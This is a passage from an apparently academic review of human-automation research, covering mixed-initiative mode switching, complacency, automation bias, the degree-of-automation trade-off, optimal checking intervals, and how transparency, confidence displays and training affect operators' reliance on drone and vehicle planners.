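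Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. As in the robot experiment described earlier, laser noise sometimes disrupted the automation, and a picture-matching task sometimes distracted the operator.

| Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload (0–100) | Switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Operator or system | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
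| System only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |

Both arrangements with automatic switching were significantly faster than leaving switching to the operator. However, the operator-only results came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of the gain. In the mixed arrangement, the system made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and none for four people. So few switches seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds by themselves, although people may have worked faster because they knew the robot wouldn't stand idle.

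Practice at driving the same route could explain the system-only result, though Chiou and colleagues rightly point out that practice at choosing when to switch could not, because people couldn't switch. The comparison between the two newer arrangements is fairer, since people did both in the same experiment in varying order. They were 18 seconds faster when the operator and system both chose the mode than when the system alone did.

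In a second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. This time the researchers tested all the arrangements together. People took 328 seconds on average when only they could switch modes and 350 seconds when the system could too, but the difference wasn't significant. No arrangement except operator-only switching was significantly faster than driving by joystick throughout (366 seconds).

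The researchers blame a "conflict for control". Some people drove up to a hazard sign to read it, which the trigger registered as a failure to approach the goal, so the system switched to autonomous driving and they switched back. The mixed arrangement had 15.1 switches per trial, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. People generally trusted the system but sometimes found it intrusive. Trials with more automatic switches took longer, though this could also be because struggling operators set off the trigger more often.

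### Two hundred searchers

An operator who has to make every decision for a large team of robots can delay the work. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) had people supervise 200 simulated robots looking for five missing persons. The robots reported objects, and the operator decided which ones came from a missing person's backpack.

Under adaptive control, the robots chose where to search and began a closer search whenever the operator confirmed a backpack item. Under adaptable control, the operator decided when the robots changed how they searched. Under mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the robots could initiate the change.

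In the first experiment, with 12 people, the arrangement made no significant difference to how many missing persons they found. Doubling the number of irrelevant objects from 200 to 400 also made no significant difference to how many they found, although operators then took longer to sort the objects.

In the second experiment, with 18 people, the researchers made the robots slower and halved their chance of detecting an object in a sweep. Participants now found significantly fewer missing persons under adaptive control than under mixed-initiative or adaptable control, which tied. Under mixed-initiative control, operators also sorted objects faster and spent less time managing the robots than under adaptable control. The robots were never idle, whereas under adaptable control they were idle 18 per cent of the time.

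Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative was best overall. That is fair if one counts these advantages, but mixed initiative didn't find more people than leaving the choice to the operator. They think it requires that the operator and the robots be good at different things, that the robots be able to make progress without waiting, and that the operator be able to direct many of them quickly.

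### Do workload and the strength of the automation explain the results?

| Experiment | Automation | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidwell and colleagues | Image aid, up to a veto level | Several tasks at once, higher when operators chose | Operator's choice slightly better for change detection, trigger slightly faster on images |
| Ruff and colleagues | Same kind of image aid | Several tasks at once | No significant difference between performance-based and timed changes |
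| Miller | Right 80% of the time | About 52 out of 100 | No significant difference in performance between triggers |
| Chiou and colleagues, simulation | Good driving except in laser noise | 29 to 44 out of 100 | Automatic switching faster, but practice may explain it |
| Chiou and colleagues, real robot | Same software, hindered by noise and an unmapped box | 26 to 39 out of 100 | No significant difference |
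| Hardin and Goodrich, first experiment | 50% chance of detection in a wide sweep | 200 or 400 irrelevant objects | No significant difference in people found |
| Hardin and Goodrich, second experiment | 25% chance of detection, slower robots | High | System alone found the fewest people |

Workload alone is a poor explanation for why automatic switching helps. If overload were the main reason, automatic switching should help most where workload is highest. The robot experiments fit this loosely, since automatic switching did better in the simulation, where workload ratings were generally higher. But doubling the number of irrelevant objects in the search for missing persons gave automatic switching no advantage, and Kidwell and colleagues' participants detected changes better when they chose the level of automation themselves, despite the extra work.

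The strength of the automation explains somewhat more. Robots with good sensors found about as many missing persons whoever was in charge, while robots with poor sensors needed the operator's judgement. These results come from two experiments with different numbers of people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

It doesn't explain the robot results as well, because both experiments used the same driving software. The more important difference there was probably whether the system had the right goal. In the simulation the goal was to get to the end and back, but in the offices people sometimes changed their immediate goal without telling the robot. A trigger that measures progress towards the old goal will then count useful work as failure, however well the robot drives.

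Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the system negotiate a switch, so that either can refuse. A simple version would be management by exception, in which the system changes the mode unless the operator objects within ten seconds. Someone driving up to a hazard sign could then press a button to keep control, and someone absorbed in another task would still get help after ten seconds.

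## When does trust become over-reliance?

Over-reliance means relying on automation when checking it or taking over would give a better expected result. Having ten seconds to object to a plan helps an operator only if she is looking. After watching the station plan two hundred good detours, she may have stopped looking, and that may be sensible. Neither high trust nor a missed failure proves that she relies on the automation too much. Judging that requires knowing how much time and effort checking would have taken and what harm it would have prevented.

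### Checking too little and deferring too much

Complacency means checking the automation too little, as when the station fails to detect a radar that is plainly visible in the second drone's video and the operator never opens the video. Automation bias means letting the automation's advice replace other evidence, as when the station reports a missile launcher and the operator accepts the detour even though she can see in the video that it is a hay wagon.

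Researchers also divide the resulting errors into omission and commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt, as with the radar. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as with the hay wagon. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

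Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined both kinds of error at the first failure after a run of correct operation. They link missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias. This pairing is convenient for an experiment but doesn't always hold. An operator who accepts the hay-wagon detour without opening the video makes an error of commission because they checked too little. The station would record the same acceptance if the operator had looked at the wagon and deferred to the advice, but a reminder to open the video would help only in the first case.

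The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Busy operators may be neglecting the automation, or they may be spending their time on tasks where it is more useful. Researchers often measure complacency by how many more malfunctions people miss with automation than under manual control, but this measure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

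### False alarms and misses

A detector can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing something, and each failure should change an operator's behaviour differently. Suppose the drones fly 1,000 legs and meet a dangerous radar on 50 of them. The engineers can make the detector sensitive, so that it reacts to faint signals, or strict, so that it reacts only to strong ones.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
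|---|---|---|
| Radars detected | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 61% |
| Silent legs that hide a radar | 5 of 860 | 20 of 951 |

With the sensitive detector, two out of three alarms are false. The operator will probably start to answer them more slowly or ignore some, but she has little reason to search the video when there is no alarm. With the strict detector, she should respond quickly to an alarm, but when there is none, a radar is about four times as likely to be present as with the sensitive detector. She should therefore keep looking at the video herself, which leaves less time for the radio.

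Ignoring true alarms would usually be under-reliance, and trusting a detector's silence when it misses two radars in five could easily be over-reliance. An operator may do both with the same equipment, so a single reliance score would hide the problem. The two effects may also interact, because false alarms are easier to notice than misses and could lower her trust in the detector even when it is silent.

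### What more automation does to recovery

An operator who leaves more of the work to the automation may be less prepared to take over when it breaks down. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and two others tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task or worked at a higher level within a stage.

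For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
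| Performance on other tasks while it works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload, and four found no relation.

These values measure how consistently the results followed the degree of automation, not how large the differences were. A mode that delays recovery by one second could have the same tau as one that delays it by a minute. The researchers also treated every non-significant difference as a tie, so small experiments pull the averages towards zero. They counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor situation awareness. The last row therefore can't show that lost awareness causes over-reliance, because it partly measures the same errors.

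The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and her co-authors conclude that people should stay involved in choosing actions if recovery matters. But only two of the six experiments tested recovery, and two members of the meta-analysis team had helped run both, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it appears.

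An older experiment also doesn't fit that conclusion well. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators recovered less well when they no longer carried out the actions themselves, while automating the choice between options was associated with lower workload and higher situation awareness. Even if the boundary is real, it doesn't separate management by consent from management by exception, because the system selects the action in both.

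### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or at one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of faults, and their situation awareness appeared to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

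Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failure was the wrong kind to test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator, a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure software kept working, and software that helps crews manage faults should make a stuck valve easier to deal with. This seems a good objection, and it explains the result without appealing to expertise.

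They also point out that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews reported more of the expected out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than performance. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference in performance.

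However, Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis did not include real operators in complex real-world settings, and they say it is an open question whether the model applies to such work. Jamieson and Skraaning had gone further in their earlier response to Kaber, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If so, findings transfer poorly from student experiments to control rooms, and also from nuclear control rooms to drone stations.

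### Four drones and their mistakes

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four modes in a task much closer to the search mission. It analysed data from 41 people with an average age of 24, about half of whom had never flown a drone. Each person completed four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers, and each soldier then had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral.

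In the manual mode, the participant chose the label. In the advice mode, the drone suggested one, and in the consent mode it selected one for the participant to confirm or change. In the veto mode, the drone labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could correct the label afterwards. The veto mode is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so it offers less protection than a countdown during which the operator can object before the system acts.

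| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Chose an unsafe route for a convoy | 4 people | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto did significantly better than manual and advice on the first three measures and did not differ significantly from each other. The route choices are too few to compare.

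The drones missed two targets in every mission and, except in the manual mode, mislabelled two more. Participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected in the veto mode, where they also found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency, much as Mitchell's team did when operators using management by exception attacked targets that headquarters had removed. But Rebensky's team reports no significance tests for these mistakes. The veto mode also hid wrong labels in a list of solved cases, while the consent mode showed participants every label, so the display could account for some of the difference.

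Someone who did nothing in the veto mode would have scored roughly 83 or 85 per cent, depending on whether a mission had 24 or 26 targets (the paper gives both figures). This is about what the average person scored by labelling every target by hand. Participants actually scored 88.5 per cent in the veto mode, so they corrected about one of the drones' four mistakes, if they added none of their own. They did only slightly better in the consent mode, although they had to confirm every label.

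It was therefore quite reasonable for participants to let the drones do the labeling instead of doing it manually. Not checking the drones' labels is harder to defend, because participants had no radio to answer and little else to do.

Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between modes (p = 0.26), so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the mode in which most mistakes went uncorrected. The researchers treated extra photographs taken by hand as a sign of distrust, and people took the most in the advice mode. However, the combined test of trust ratings and photographs fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also excluded six people with extreme trust ratings or photograph counts, who may have been the clearest cases of over-reliance or under-reliance.

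### Rain, swerves and videos

Drivers' trust and reliance can change at different rates. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured both in a simulator with 40 people aged 19 to 52 who had little or no experience of automated driving. While the car drove itself along a motorway, participants could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. They rated their trust aloud eight times in each 15-minute drive.

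Participants first drove in sunshine with highly reliable automation. The second drive had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. The researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how well the second drive went, though everyone received the full amount.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.3 | 3.3 |
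| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the car less, took over more often and watched the road more in the higher-risk drive, and all three differences were large and significant. The reason is less clear, because the swerves were evidence of worse automation as well as greater danger. The low-risk drive also always came first, though Ebinger and colleagues reasonably argue that practice tends to raise trust, which would have reduced the drop in trust they found.

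In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early on for half the drivers and late for the others. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one. The difference was not significant, but with 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of timing.

In the early group, trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second failure and kept rising over the next ratings until it recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the car failed and went back to the video once it drove properly. Their trust took longer to recover, so someone going by their trust ratings at that point might have expected them to be more watchful than they were. Ebinger and colleagues caution that they can't tell from the data whether trust and monitoring really change differently over time.

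Earlier research on cars that need constant supervision is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road markedly more with the automation on, while others did not. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers adjusted in the right direction, but this doesn't establish that they watched the road enough, since a driver who spends 27 per cent of a rainy drive watching videos may still be over-relying on the car.

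### Too early or too late

A supervisor who intervenes only by exception often has to judge whether an emerging problem will resolve itself, whereas a driver can see a swerve and take the wheel. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods explored this difficulty in 1999 for a proposed air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The controllers would mostly have been supervising pilots, but supervisors of automation face a similar problem.

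Dekker and Woods showed four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported starting a climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. A controller suggested immediately taking control of all the incoming aircraft. Others objected that this would cause a scramble and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Having every pilot announce each move would flood the controller with messages, and controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning would be little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they needed to do anything.

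The group couldn't decide when to intervene without also deciding how many aircraft to control and how closely. They faced what Dekker and Woods call a double bind. If they intervened early, they wouldn't know which aircraft the problem would affect, so they would have to restrict many of them on little evidence. If they waited, they would know more, but they would have to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft in a worsening situation.

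Our operator would face this choice if two drones began to converge near the ridge. The planner will probably separate them, so if she steps in at once, she will probably interrupt two searches unnecessarily. But if she waits until the planner has clearly failed, she may have only seconds to work out where both drones are going.

An alarm that sounds when the drones come within a set distance doesn't remove the problem. If the distance is large, the alarm goes off while the planner can still handle the situation, and if it is small, the operator has to take over the drones in the middle of an emergency. Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that reports when it is having increasing difficulty.

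Experience may not teach an operator when to intervene. If she intervenes early and nothing happens, she can't tell whether she prevented a collision or intervened unnecessarily. After several such cases she may start to wait longer, until a close call makes her intervene early again. Practitioners described this pattern to Dekker and Woods.

Their study was exploratory. Six people discussed a still picture without time pressure, so the results can't show how often supervisors get the timing wrong. The claim that training cannot remove the dilemma also goes beyond what they tested. But the basic conflict exists regardless of the sample, because waiting for more evidence leaves less time to act on it. A late intervention therefore isn't necessarily over-reliance, since waiting may have been the better choice at the time.

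### How often should an operator check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a similar objection to the idea of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with several displays has to look away from each at times, and will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. On Moray and Inagaki's view, she is complacent only if she checks less often than the optimal rate.

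A simple model gives that rate. Suppose she checks the planner every *T* minutes.

- Each check costs *c*, including the work she neglects meanwhile. Checking therefore costs *c*/*T* per minute.
- The planner fails at random, on average *p* times per minute. Each failure does harm at a rate of *L* per minute until she finds it.
- A failure is equally likely at any point between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 minutes on average and costs *LT*/2. Failures therefore cost *pLT*/2 per minute.

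The total cost per minute is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{pLT}{2}$$

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{pL}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{pL}}$$

Suppose a check loses the operator 0.2 points, the planner fails 0.01 times a minute (once in 100 minutes), and an undetected failure loses the operator 10 points a minute. The best interval between checks is then √(0.4/0.1) = 2 minutes. If failures are 100 times rarer, the best interval is 20 minutes, which is only ten times longer because of the square root.

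| Interval between checks | Cost per minute, *p* = 0.01 | Cost per minute, *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 minutes | **0.20** | 0.10 |
| 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 20 minutes | 1.01 | **0.02** |

Checking every 20 minutes is optimal for the more reliable planner but serious over-reliance on the less reliable one. Checking the more reliable planner every 2 minutes is a form of under-reliance and leads to about five times the minimum loss. Small departures from the optimum matter little, since checking twice or half as often adds only 25 per cent to the loss.

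With the more reliable planner, even a perfect checker leaves a failure undetected for 10 minutes on average, and finds it within the first minute only one time in 20. An experimenter who counted slow detections would call her complacent. The best interval between checks also depends on workload, and doubles if heavy radio traffic makes each check take four times as much attention. Some of the complacency that researchers find when people have several tasks could therefore be a sensible use of attention.

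Whether an operator counts as complacent can depend on which model of optimal monitoring is used. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an optimal strategy for a flight simulation in which one of the tasks was automated. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the optimum. Under the square-root formula, they would have had good reason to check less often. A researcher therefore has to justify the model, as well as measure how people monitor, before calling anyone complacent.

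The formula also assumes that every check reveals any failure and that harm builds up steadily. If a faulty drone hits the ridge after three minutes, a check every 20 minutes will usually come too late, so the operator needs much more frequent checks or a different safeguard.

She also doesn't know *p*, and she can infer less about it from a good record than she may think. Suppose the planner has worked for 10 hours without failing. A planner that fails 0.005 times a minute would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that, and she would need to check it roughly every 3 minutes. Working for 40 hours without a failure rules out rates above about 0.00125 a minute with the same confidence, which supports an interval of nearly 6 minutes between checks. To justify a 20-minute interval by the same cautious method, she would need 500 hours without a failure.

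## What helps operators rely on automation appropriately?

An operator can't tell from even a long record of good detours whether the next one is bad. Designers have tried to help with displays of the planner's reasoning or confidence, with training, and with controls for changing the planner's goals. Several of these remedies raise trust, but an operator who puts more trust in a bad detour is worse off. A remedy works if it brings the operator's reliance closer to what the system can do.

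### Two rates instead of one score

The best test of appropriate reliance has the system make both right and wrong proposals, then measures the share of right proposals the operator accepts (the correct acceptance rate) and the share of wrong proposals she rejects (the correct rejection rate). Researchers should report the two rates separately, because a combined score can improve while she gets worse at catching mistakes. In this illustration, the planner is right on 80 of 100 detours.

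| | Right detours accepted | Wrong detours rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 85% | 60% | 80 |
| Display A | 92% | 60% | 86 |
| Display B | 92% | 45% | 83 |

With display B she makes three more correct decisions than with no display, but only because she agrees more often with a planner that is usually right. Someone who accepted every detour would make 80 correct decisions and catch none of the planner's mistakes.

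Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell right from wrong from her general readiness to agree:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the share of correct proposals the operator accepts, *F* is the share of wrong proposals she accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher sensitivity, *d′*, means she distinguishes right from wrong proposals better. A more negative bias, *c*, means she is more inclined to accept proposals.

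With Display B, the operator's sensitivity barely changes (from 1.29 to 1.28), and her bias moves from −0.39 to −0.77. Display A raises her sensitivity to 1.66, but she catches no more wrong detours than before. A paper can therefore truthfully report that operators use automation more accurately even when they miss just as many of its mistakes.

Display B could still be worth having. With it, she accepts 5.6 more right detours and 3 more wrong ones in every 100, so it helps overall if accepting a wrong detour does less than about 1.9 times the harm of rejecting a right one. That may be true when a wrong detour wastes a few minutes, but not when it leads over a missile battery.

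### Showing the planner's reasons

Transparency means letting the operator see what the automation is doing and why. Many designs follow a model with three levels. The first shows the system's goals and proposed action, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the predicted outcome. For a detour, the first level could show the new route, the second the radar range assumed in planning it, and the third the expected delay and its uncertainty.

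In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency with people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an automated agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that such gains made the work slower and more demanding. But an improvement in either of the two rates can raise performance, and later experiments suggest that usually only one improves.

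A display can be useful without continuing to raise trust. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments in which trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. That seems reasonable, since operators who learn where a system's output is uncertain have no obvious reason to trust it more.

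*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites three reviews, including a systematic review by Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), that overall associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or perceived workload. The studies cover tasks from air traffic control to search and rescue.

In the paper's own experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on each of 200 missions, after a computer had recommended one. They had to consider travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, as well as factors such as rain along the route. The recommendation was right 75 per cent of the time. With low transparency, students saw how much weight the computer gave to each criterion. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each criterion and a graph of the factors included in its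 calculation.

High transparency made decisions faster, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. Students accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers from the same group repeated the comparison in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), with advice that was right 80 per cent of the time, and then pooled six of the group's experiments.

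| High compared with low transparency | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Bias towards agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 experiment, 131 students | More | No significant difference | Stronger |
| 2025, first experiment, 73 students | 92% against 88% | No significant difference | Stronger |
| 2025, second experiment, 88 students | More | No significant difference | No significant difference |
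| Six experiments pooled | More | No significant difference | Stronger |

This matches the pattern of display A. It is a benefit, because wrongly rejecting good advice also does harm, but it does little to reduce over-reliance. The results could also be worse in other settings. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which more transparency lowered the correct rejection rate and made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

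The way mistakes appeared on the screen may explain part of this. When the computer overlooked a factor, that factor's symbol was missing from the graph, so students had to compare the graph with the map to notice. When the advice was right, the graph was complete and easy to agree with. A display that marked every overlooked factor on the map might do more to help users reject wrong advice, though these experiments didn't test one.

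Operators also need time and practice to benefit from transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier work, transparency did not offset the harm from time pressure or a second task. In their second experiment, high transparency improved sensitivity among students who had it in the last of three blocks, but not among those who had it in the first. An operator who first sees the planner's reasoning during a busy mission may get nothing from it.

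### Reasons on request

Operators might read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting students choose high or low transparency for each mission. The students chose high transparency on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although the high-transparency display appeared just as quickly. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 students never chose it and 4 always did.

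They chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, which was sensible. A larger loss of bonus money for a wrong choice did not significantly change how often they chose it. This is more worrying, because one might expect operators to look harder when the stakes rise.

Letting operators choose the transparency level did not help them distinguish right from wrong advice better than either fixed level did. Choosing also raised perceived workload in the first experiment. In the second, it raised trust compared with low transparency, so measuring trust alone would have made it look beneficial.

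The students may have asked for explanations too rarely, but this is hard to establish because they asked more often on difficult missions. Comparing their accuracy with and without explanations would therefore make the explanations look less useful than they were. Granting a random half of their requests would give a fairer comparison.

### Showing how sure the system is

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that appropriate reliance has to change as a system's performance fluctuates. A route planner, for example, may be nearly always right over flat ground and often wrong in a narrow valley. An operator who knows only that its average accuracy is 80 per cent can judge roughly how often to agree with it, but not whether to accept a particular detour.

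In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots continually updated information about how confident an automated aid was in its advice. The aid helped them detect and handle icing in flight. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that these pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but that many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

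On average, students in the 2024 experiment who saw a similar display did no better on any measure than those who didn't. The display, shown to about half of the students, said whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 and 60 per cent. They did pay attention to it. When confidence was lower, they rejected more advice, both right and wrong, took longer and reported more workload, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

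The two results are easier to reconcile after working out how useful the labels were. Suppose high and low confidence are equally common, as they were for the students, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice.

| | High-confidence advice right | Low-confidence advice right | Correct if one accepts everything | Correct if one rejects all low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
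| Pilots | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |
| Students | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Low-confidence advice to the pilots was probably wrong, so even a crude rule would have helped them a lot. The last two figures in their row are illustrative because their aid also had a variable-confidence state. For the students, low-confidence advice was still more likely to be right than wrong, so they could benefit only by using the label as a reason to check, and their checks didn't catch enough errors.

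A confidence display should be more valuable when checking competes with other work. Under the earlier rule, a check is worthwhile if *p* · *q* · *H* exceeds *c*. Suppose the operator notices half of all wrong detours when she checks, a wrong detour wastes 60 seconds and a check takes 10 seconds. At 90 per cent confidence, a check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 seconds on average, so she should go back to the radio. At 60 per cent, it saves 12 seconds, so she should check. The students had no radio to attend to, so they had no use for the time they could have saved by not checking confident advice.

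Some evidence supports this explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that people did benefit from alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", in experiments where they did a second task at the same time. Adding a second task to the vehicle experiment would test the explanation directly.

Confidence displays themselves require attention. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review of 52 papers, note that showing a system's uncertainty affects workload, where people look and their situation awareness. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a small preliminary study of pilots' requirements for an aid that helps choose a diversion airport, pilots were unwilling to work out during an emergency how far to trust the aid. They wanted its trustworthiness guaranteed, and seemed to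 prefer unobtrusive hints about relevant data to a ranked list of options. No designer can offer that guarantee, but it is reasonable to object to weighing up percentages in an emergency.

A system can save operators' attention by prompting them only when they seem to be relying on it too much or too little. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) proposes detecting this poor calibration from what people do, whereas other researchers have tried using eye movements. Both methods need a good estimate of what the automation can do at that moment. If the estimate of the planner's ability in the valley is too high, the prompts will push the operator towards the wrong detours.

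### Preparing operators before the mission

Telling operators how reliable the automation is takes almost no effort, but it mostly changes how often they agree with it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, published as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which people were told the reliability before each block of missions. When reliability was low, high transparency helped them reject wrong advice more often and correct advice less often. When reliability was high, transparency did not help them catch the automation's remaining mistakes, possibly because they saw little reason to study the display.

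This is awkward for designers, because automation good enough to deploy will usually be in the high-reliability group. Operators will be told, correctly, that it rarely fails, and will then tend to miss a failure when one occurs.

Letting trainees experience failures may make the warning more convincing. Vu and colleagues report that people who expect too much of automation perform worse with it, partly because they don't expect to handle failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The experience reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, and complacent participants were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

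Such training leads operators to spend time on extra checks, and the failure rate they see in training affects how many they make. Suppose the planner fails once in 500 detours, but the trainer makes it fail once in 5 so that every trainee sees a failure in the first hour. A trainee who assumes the real rate is the same will expect 100 times as many failures as actually occur. By the square-root formula, she will check ten times as often as she should. The trainer can still stage frequent failures, but should tell her the true rate and explain which conditions cause them.

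Priming is a more direct way to try to set trust, by giving people a favourable or unfavourable impression of the automation beforehand. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) primed three groups differently before they supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles with an automated scheduler. Frequent video game players tended to trust the scheduler too much, and those primed to trust it less achieved about 10 per cent better system performance than those primed to trust it more.

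Both of those groups had received priming, so the gap may come partly from damage done by the favourable impression. The advantage also applied to gamers, who trusted the automation too much to begin with. Lowering the trust of an operator who already rejects good plans would make her under-reliance worse. A trainer therefore needs to know whether an operator trusts the automation too much or too little before priming her. Even then, an impression of the whole system does not help the operator pick out the bad plan.

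### Letting operators set the planner's goals

Sometimes a plan is bad only because the planner optimises for the wrong goal. A planner that maximises the area searched will keep sending drones over new ground when the operator wants one to stay with a possible survivor. She can reject its proposals one by one, but changing the goal would improve them. This adjusts the automation to better fit what she wants to rely on it for, rather than adjusting her reliance to fit the automation.

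Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built such a control into a scheduler for four simulated unmanned vehicles, one of them armed. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let operators switch five goals on or off:

- covering as much area as possible
- carrying out the search and waiting tasks the operator had created
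- tracking targets already found
- destroying hostile targets
- saving fuel

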